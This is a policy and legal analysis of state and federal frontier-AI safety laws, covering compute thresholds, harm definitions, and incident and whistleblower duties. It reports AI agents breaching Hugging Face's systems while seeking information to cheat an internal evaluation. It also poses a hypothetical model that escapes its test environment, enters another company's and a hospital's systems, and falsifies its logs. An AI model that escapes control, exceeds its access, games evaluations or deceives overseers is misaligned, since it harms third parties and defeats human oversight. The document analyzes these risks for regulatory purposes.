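Voluntary commitments draw on developers' own knowledge, are easy to revise, and can take effect much faster than laws. The Accord's auditors are due three months after the signing ceremony, whereas the Illinois audit requirement starts almost 18 months after Governor Pritzker signed it. Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and use the same practices in several countries. Companies can also focus on safety rather than on reducing legal risk.

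Legislators can turn voluntary commitments that work into law, as three states did when they made safety frameworks compulsory. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes existing commitments and testing partnerships as building blocks for a federal law. But companies that make voluntary commitments do not always support strong laws. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that Anthropic should be judged "on the basis of its actions". He pointed out that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would restrict the government's power to block dangerous models.

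Competition makes caution more expensive. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Suppose two developers are each considering a six-week delay to improve security. Delaying costs a developer $2 billion if its rival carries on, but $500 million if both delay. Each developer's delay also lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt both companies, and that reduction in risk is worth $300 million to each.

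A developer that delays alone loses $1.7 billion, but if both developers delay, each gains $100 million. Both would therefore like an agreement, but each would do even better by carrying on while the other delayed and winning its customers. An unenforced promise probably would not hold, while a law that applied to both would solve the problem. The numbers would be different after a public security failure, when customers and regulators may punish a company for carrying on, which may explain why the pauses of 2026 happened without an agreement.

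### How existing law treats these promises

A company can break the law by breaking a public promise, even if no AI statute covers it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, and it has often applied this rule to companies that violated their own privacy policies. It could also apply the rule to a developer that advertised outside audits and never hired an auditor. A promise to "advance AI safety research" is probably too vague to enforce this way. The FTC would also struggle to win a case against a company that openly changed its policy before acting on the change, as Anthropic did in February.

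The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first deceptive claim. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy claims in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. To make safety promises binding from the start, a legislature would have to penalize the first breach. It may also want an enforcer outside the administration that negotiated the promises. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

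Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a pause. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani reports that the suit relies largely on events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for coordination and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

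Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement, and similar public statements alone are not enough. If they can, the companies may not be able to defend the agreement as a safety measure. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Courts are usually more tolerant of joint safety standards that leave companies free to compete. The Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly on standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

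Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, customers could still sue for triple damages. Congress could exempt specified safety measures. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defense for some agreements that the government approves and supervises for national defense, though a pact to slow AI development would be an unusual use of it.

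The First Amendment limits how hard officials can press companies to cooperate. Officials may try to persuade, but they may not threaten legal consequences to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers followed up, and a distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor had been legally free to ignore the commission. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Court allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue its claim that a New York regulator had threatened insurers to make them cut ties with the group.

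An invitation to join the June review program is probably lawful persuasion. The request to delay GPT-5.6 is harder to classify, because the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw its best models. A court would ask what power the officials had over OpenAI, what they said, and whether the company reasonably took the request as a threat. OpenAI would also have to show that releasing a model is speech, a question courts have not settled. A statute could reduce the risk of coercion by requiring officials to make such requests in writing, give their reasons, and state that a company may refuse without penalty.

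## Deciding which developers, models and harms are covered

The federal review framework of August 2026 covers state-of-the-art models but doesn't clearly define them. That may be tolerable in a voluntary program, but a company needs to know in advance whether a law with penalties applies to it. The three state laws put the heaviest duties on companies that have trained a frontier model and have enough revenue to count as large frontier developers. Most of those duties concern only the harms that the laws define as catastrophic. Defining any of these categories too narrowly leaves out dangerous models, while defining them too broadly makes harmless developers pay for audits and paperwork.

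### Counting training operations

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its 10^26-operation training threshold only to foundation models, which learn from broad data, produce general output and can adapt to many tasks. The law therefore excludes a model that only designs proteins, however dangerous it is.

Legislatures count the operations used in training because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and because developers know before training roughly how much they will use. Testing for dangerous abilities would measure the risk more directly, but it can't be done until the model exists.

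Anyone who knows a model's size and how much data it was trained on can estimate *C*, the number of operations used to train it, with the formula *C = 6ND*. *N* is the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) used for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Predicting a token takes two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the rest do not count toward *N*.

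Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. *C* is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, just over the usual threshold of 10^26. With 100 billion active parameters and the same data, *C* is 3 × 10^25, less than a third of that threshold. The smaller model would still fall under the superintelligence bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in late September, which has a threshold of 10^25 according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The European Union's AI Act sets the same threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

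| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented large model | 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Invented smaller model | 100 billion | 50 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

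The estimate for Llama matches the figure Meta published. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, claimed that its V3 model performed about as well as the leading closed models of its time, with roughly a thirtieth of the computation threshold in the American laws.

The formula covers only the main training run, but the statutory count also includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks). A developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations on the main run would exceed the 10^26 threshold if it used slightly more than 7 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning.

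### What the count misses

In a method called distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities with a fraction of the computation, and the state laws do not clearly count the computation used to train the large model toward the small model's total. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a distilled model if training it cost more than $5 million. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such clause.

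Fine-tuning creates a similar gap. Someone who downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations can remove its safeguards with very little further computation. California counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough computing power, so the downloader probably has no duties. SB 1047 would have covered people who fine-tuned a large model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, but removing safeguards usually costs far less. The original developer is still responsible for considering foreseeable misuse of a model it releases.

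Models can also do better when they use more computation on each answer, by reasoning for longer or comparing many attempts. This computation does not count toward the threshold, so a model below the threshold that works on a problem for days could be more dangerous than one above it that answers immediately.

The largest problem is that training keeps getting more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match the invented large model with fewer than 10^26 operations after about two months, and with 3 × 10^25 after 16 months. The estimate is uncertain, but even a much slower rate would leave a fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

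Cheaper chips cause the opposite error. If one chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If the price of computing fell by three quarters, they would cost $35 million, and many more companies could reach that threshold with models well behind the best ones.

The FRONTIER Act's July text, which Representative Trahan's office posted online, would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold if it proved too low, but never lower it, even though the official would have to consider gains in efficiency. If models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Sanders-Casar bill would let the head of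 a new federal department adjust the threshold annually. A drafter who wants the threshold to keep up with the technology should let an agency raise or lower it, with public reasons and advance notice.

The threshold needs to be more precise when crossing it has more serious consequences. If a harmless model is above the threshold, the state laws require its developer to run some tests and file some reports. The Sanders-Casar bill would bar the developer from training the model until a new department had staff and rules.

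### Revenue, spending and the case for regulating companies

California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The version of New York's law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 instead selected developers by how much they spent on computing, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). An amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 introduced the revenue test (Pozza, Scott and White).

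The federal proposals set different revenue and spending thresholds for developers. The FRONTIER Act defines a large frontier developer as one that had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It adds a tier of "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

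These differences can decide which developers are covered. Suppose three developers have each trained a general model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and that this is enough compute to meet the threshold in Anthropic's proposal.

| Invented developer | Large under the state laws? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? | Covered by Anthropic's proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product or revenue, spending $2 billion a year on AI research | No | No | Yes |
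| Retailer with $50 billion in annual revenue, none of it from AI, that spent $300 million on AI over three years | Yes | No | No |
| Start-up earning $300 million a year from AI and spending $400 million a year on AI research | No | Yes | No |

The laboratory is the most worrying omission. Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Under the state laws, such a company could build a very capable model and still have only the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer. The retailer is wrongly treated as a large frontier developer because of its grocery sales. Anthropic's test handles both cases better because it counts AI revenue and treats high research spending as sufficient by itself. Its weakness is that companies have some freedom to decide what they book as AI research.

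In their 2025 essay, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further and argue for regulating the company rather than the model, with developers selected by a measure such as total spending on AI research. They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company works, including how it protects its model weights and what it does with unreleased models. A single model's operation count is a poor guide to either. A company-wide rule would also cover the hypothetical smaller model if a large developer had trained it, and would exempt small companies entirely.

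The main objection to covering developers by company size is that a small company may build something dangerous. The California legislature conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. A rule that applies to a whole company can also cover too much, since a firm may spend $1 billion on AI that recommends films or steers warehouse robots.

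The state laws combine the two approaches by placing their heaviest duties only on companies that both train a frontier model and meet a revenue test. A company's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. This protects small developers well, but the heaviest duties don't cover a dangerous model if it isn't a frontier model or its developer has too little revenue. A drafter who is more worried about gaps in coverage could apply the full duties to any company that meets a spending test, and separately to any model that shows dangerous capabilities in testing, whoever made it.

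Singling out a few large companies can create a First Amendment problem if a court decides that the law burdens speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the state taxed the ink and paper that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a handful of publishers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax, partly because a tax on so few papers could become a way to punish them. But in the 2025 TikTok case, the Court accepted that the platform's scale and foreign control justified treating it differently. It would therefore help a state to record its reasons for a threshold. The reason given in SB 53's findings is to track the most advanced models without burdening companies behind the frontier. That reason supports the compute threshold better than the revenue test, because a company with high revenue, such as a large retailer, can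 also be behind the frontier.

### Which harms count

The numbers in these laws have mostly converged, but the causes they count still differ.

| Law or bill | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Causes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited oversight; comparable grave harms |
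| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with the same four kinds of weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful oversight; evading control |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | As in the state laws, plus help with cyber weapons |
| Anthropic's proposal (for blocking a model) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; escape from the developer's control |
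| Sanders-Casar bill | No number | No number | AI that surpasses people in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity |

The Illinois entry is based on the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the definitions in the signed law are close to those of California and New York.

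An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The choice of casualty figure probably matters less than it seems to, because the definition concerns the risk of a disaster, and a model that could help someone kill 50 people with a pathogen could usually help them kill 100. None of the state laws sets a minimum probability. They refer to a "foreseeable and material risk", and a developer could reasonably disagree with the attorney general about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is material.

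The list of causes matters more. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a regional power grid, directing every step himself, and 60 people die. The state definitions would not cover this attack, although it is among the disasters people most often fear from AI. They count a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and their weapons clause omits cyber weapons. SB 1047 would have counted the attack if the model gave precise instructions, and the FRONTIER Act would count it if the model gave help that was not publicly available. States could close the gap by adding cyber weapons to the weapons clause.

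All three state laws also require the harm to come from a single incident. If a model helped 30 poisoners kill two people each, the 60 deaths would probably not count. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act draft had no such requirement, but the FRONTIER Act restored it. The requirement keeps ordinary crime and product accidents out of a law about catastrophes, but it also excludes dangers that build up slowly.

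The damage figure in the state laws counts damage to property or loss of it, but not falls in share prices. An attack that stopped a payment network for a week could cost shops well over $1 billion in sales while destroying almost nothing, and a court would have to decide whether lost sales are lost property. The earlier version of SB 53 covered damage to "rights in money or property", which would have made it easier to argue that lost sales count.

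The state laws and the FRONTIER Act exclude lawful activity of the federal government, harm the model did not materially contribute to, and information publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. The last exclusion protects developers whose models repeat a textbook. It is harder to apply when a model gathers facts from 40 scientific papers and arranges them into working instructions, because the instructions may not be available elsewhere in a similar form even though each fact is public.

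Some bills cover other kinds of harm. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill, lists loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming by a model and significant erosion of civil liberties or markets, according to a summary by Congress Docket. This list would include warning signs that appear long before anyone dies. But a successful new product could also significantly erode a market, so the definition could burden developers that have done nothing dangerous.

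The Sanders-Casar bill defines the AI it bans by capability, and the definition has changed. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some would say existing models already meet that test. The Standard reports that the introduced bill sets a higher bar, covering AI that surpasses people in most fields. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Under *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), a criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, but researchers do not agree on how to measure human cognitive ability across most fields. Limiting the penalty to reckless violations, as the bill reportedly does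 for individuals, would help defend it against a vagueness challenge, but naming the tests that a system must pass or fail would help more.

### Internal use, open weights and foreign developers

OpenAI had not released the model involved in the Hugging Face breach, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it. Under the state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, and catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using that model. Large developers must therefore address internal use in their safety frameworks and send summaries of the risks they find to the state. But they have to publish a report on a new model only when they make the model available to a third party, and not if the third party mainly wants to evaluate it. A company could use its best model internally for a year, perhaps to build the next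 one, without publishing that report.

None of the three state laws exempts open-weight models. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, because other people can then copy and modify the model. Covering these models makes sense for safety, since a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Few open projects reach 10^26 operations, so the burden on most of them is small. A developer might still argue that publishing weights is protected speech. Universities are a harder case, because a private university with a hospital can easily exceed $500 million in revenue and could count as a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model in California. New York avoids this problem by exempting academic research at accredited colleges in the state.

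The laws do not exempt foreign companies, and the revenue test counts sales outside the United States. New York's act applies to any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, including one behind a Chinese company's chatbot if New Yorkers can use it. But a court can penalize a foreign company only if the company has sufficient ties to the state, and putting weights on a public website may not create them. Even a company that does business in the state may have no assets there to seize. A foreign open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would also fall below the compute threshold in all three state laws, so none of them would cover it, however many people in those states ran it.

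## What developers must publish and report

Large frontier developers have four main duties under the California and Illinois laws. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents to the state, and let their safety staff warn the authorities about dangers. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same structure, except that it has no employee protections of its own. None of the three laws sets a safety level that a model must reach before release.

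The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly sets a 2028 date only for the framework and the outside audit, so the other Illinois duties appear to start on 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. National Law Review's timetable instead starts incident reports and whistleblower channels in 2028. The table compares the enacted Illinois text with the versions of the other two laws posted by AGORA and the New York State Senate.

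| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | Ten topics, on the company's website | Same topics, "in detail" | Same as California, from 1 January 2028 |
| Changes to the framework | Public, with reasons, within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Model report | On the website by release day; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
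| Summary of risks from internal use (large developers) | Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | New office in the Department of Financial Services; officials must agree to any other schedule | Emergency Management Agency; officials must agree to any other schedule |
| Incident report | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Financial Services office, within 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general, within 72 hours |
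| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Employee protection | Safety staff; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in the act | As in California, plus a wider general whistleblower law |
| Permitted redactions in public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Same | Same |
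| Statement of ownership and contacts (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Enforcer | Attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation | Attorney general; Financial Services office for ownership statements | Attorney general; Emergency Management Agency for ownership statements |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement | Same as New York |

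### Safety frameworks

In its framework, a developer must describe how it tests for dangerous capabilities, when it treats a model as potentially catastrophic, which safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also explain how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. The developer chooses the tests, thresholds and safeguards itself. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how it "approaches" each one, so a vague framework is probably easier to challenge in New York.

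The developer must then comply with its framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty for the first breach, which the FTC usually cannot do.

But a developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a framework bars the company from releasing a model until outside experts have tested it for biological risks, and the experts are running late. The company could drop that condition on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the old version still bound the company, or that leaving it on the website was misleading, but the statutes don't settle the point. A drafter could settle it by making changes take effect only on publication.

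### Model reports and confidential summaries

Every frontier developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only give a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The leading companies already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests, and these can serve as the reports.

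A developer must also publish a report when it releases a substantially modified version of a model, but the developer describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. A developer that used further training to make a model much better at hacking could try to avoid publishing a new report by defining substantial changes narrowly.

A large developer sends the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment it has made of models it uses internally, so how much it reports depends on how much it assesses.

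Developers decide what to redact from their public documents. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But they don't have to send the state an unredacted copy of a framework or model report, so a company could hide a poor test by claiming it is a trade secret.

All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition applies to every frontier developer, but the civil penalties apply only to large ones, so a smaller developer that lies about its model's risks or hides an incident breaks the law without facing a penalty under it. California's attorney general might still be able to sue under the state's general unfair competition law.

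The penalties are small even for large developers. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue above which a frontier developer counts as large. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had maximums of $10 million and $30 million. It is unclear whether a report ten days late counts as one violation or ten, which could greatly change the total penalty.

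### Employees who disclose dangers

California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter. A director or officer whom an employee accuses does not receive that disclosure.

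California offers employees stronger remedies than Illinois does. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also recover her legal fees and ask for a quick injunction. The Illinois act has none of these provisions and creates no private right to sue. An employee there would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the legislature amended at the same time to cover disclosures of violations of the AI act.

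The definition of "covered employee" leaves out many people who might notice a danger first, such as an engineer who runs training but has no safety role. In California, that engineer must rely on a general law that protects reports of legal violations but not of dangers that break no law. Illinois's general law and section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety. Section 740 partly makes up for the lack of whistleblower protections in the RAISE Act.

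Drafters who copy these provisions should correct two mistakes. California's list of people to whom covered employees may safely speak omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. In Illinois, the clause exempting employee reports from public-records requests refers to section 30 of the act, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended.

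### When a model escapes from a test

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, a developer covered by all three laws learns that a frontier model has left its test environment and entered another company's system. The model has copied some files, and nobody is hurt. The developer must report this only if it is a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define in the same way. The term covers:

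- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

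The escape by itself is probably not reportable. The developer has lost control of the model, but no one has died or been injured, and the copied files amount to far less than $1 billion in damage. The only remaining ground for reporting is deception, and a model that exploited a software flaw has broken through a control without clearly deceiving anyone. If it also falsified its logs to keep staff from noticing, the developer would have to judge whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that did not want to report could reasonably argue that the falsified logs did not show such a risk.

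If the logs were false and the developer concludes that morning that the incident qualifies, it must report to New York's Department of Financial Services office, and to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general, by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March. It has until Tuesday, 16 March to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Each report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. New York's office can pass the report to other government bodies, including the attorney general, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

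New York's 72-hour reporting deadline may be less strict than it looks. The 72 hours run either from a determination that an incident has occurred or from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, and a developer might claim that it could use the later date. Illinois avoids this argument by using only the reasonable-belief test.

If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 2 March. It probably still has to file the ordinary reports with the states.

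This 24-hour rule has a serious gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and loss of control counts as one only after it has caused death or injury. Suppose the model has entered a hospital's network and could shut down its ventilators. The patients are in imminent danger, but unless the model had also deceived its developer, the developer could argue that these laws did not require it to warn anyone until a patient was hurt. The three laws also don't require the developer to tell the owner of the system that the model entered. Legislators could close both gaps by requiring developers to report any unauthorized entry by a model into someone else's system, and any loss of control that could cause death or injury, and to notify the system's owner.

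### SB 53's first year

California officials have already considered a similar case. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the OpenAI hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were seeking information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. That looks like an attempt to deceive OpenAI, but the definition also requires defeating the developer's controls or monitoring, and cheating on a test does not necessarily do that.

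Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its tests poorly gets more time to report.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Monitoring would help developers discover incidents sooner, but the quoted proposal does not mention a duty to report them. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed. That may overstate how much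 OpenAI's position has changed, because its August 2025 letter to Newsom asked him to harmonize state rules with federal and international ones but did not name the bill (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*).

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener thinks it was a mistake to replace SB 1047 with a narrower law. In September, he and legislators from New York and Illinois asked AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026), but the request has no legal force.

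The number of incidents that developers have reported under SB 53 is not public. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce annual summaries until 1 January 2027. The summaries will contain only anonymized and aggregated information. Because there are so few frontier developers, even an anonymous description could identify the company, so officials may publish very little. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

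Frameworks are easier to find, because large developers must post them online. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. But California does not require developers to register or file their frameworks with the state, so there is no official count. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed ownership statements, which should make it easier to spot a developer without a framework.

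The best-known alleged violation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk when it released it in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute shows how a developer can benefit from unclear wording in a framework it wrote itself.

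As of early December 2026, no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 was on public record. This may be because developers are complying or because their frameworks are too loose to violate. How California handles disputes under the law will matter in other states that have copied its wording. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance abroad.

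### Transparency and weak frameworks

The main argument for transparency, made by John Bailey, is that detailed rules can't keep up with AI. A 2024 statute that listed required tests probably would not have included one for hundreds of agents joining an attack on another company, but a developer can add such a test to its framework within days. Disclosure also lets outsiders compare companies, and Bailey writes in his report for AEI that it holds developers to their safety commitments. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

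New York can also change its requirements without passing another law. Pozza and colleagues note that the new Financial Services office has rulemaking authority. The act allows the office to consider further reporting and publication requirements. It could probably use this power to require reports of near misses like the Hugging Face breach. California's Office of Emergency Services has no similar general power under SB 53.

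The main objection is that a developer can write a weak framework and comply with it. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every model for help with biological weapons, and that it will withhold any model that fails. Another promises only to consider appropriate evaluations. If both skip the outside tests, the first company may owe $1 million and the second owes nothing. The first company's lawyers will probably then advise it to make weaker promises.

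Some evidence suggests that companies are lowering their standards. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute recently warned that many leading AI companies were quietly weakening their safety commitments. SB 53 makes this harder to do quietly, because large developers must publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but it does not prevent the changes.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. It calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. The scores are low partly because the principles include matters, such as data stewardship, that SB 53 was not mainly meant to address.

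The objection is a good reason not to treat publication as proof of safety, but even a weak framework gives the public useful information about the company that wrote it. A legislature could reduce the problem without choosing the tests itself by requiring every framework to state measurable thresholds, the action the company will take when a model crosses one, and the evidence it will use to decide. The attorney general would then have specific commitments to enforce, though a developer might challenge the more detailed disclosures under the First Amendment. Illinois's audits should help detect breaches, but auditors will check whether the company complied with the law's requirements, not whether it set the right thresholds.

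### Utah's HB 286

Utah considered a broader version of the same approach in 2026. Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks, and a separate plan to protect children who use their chatbots. It would also have required developers to report safety incidents, and it would have protected employees who raised concerns. The bill failed after the White House opposed it.

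Adding child protection may make a frontier AI bill easier to explain to voters, because legislators have already heard from families whose children were harmed by chatbots. But the two kinds of harm need different definitions. An incident definition based on mass casualties would not cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager to hurt himself, and one based on harm to a child would not cover a model that breaks into another company's system. A bill that combines them should define reportable incidents separately for each plan and keep the catastrophic-risk provisions in force if a court strikes down the chatbot rules.

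## How the First Amendment limits required disclosures

A developer could challenge most of these reporting duties as compelled speech, because the First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make children salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance.

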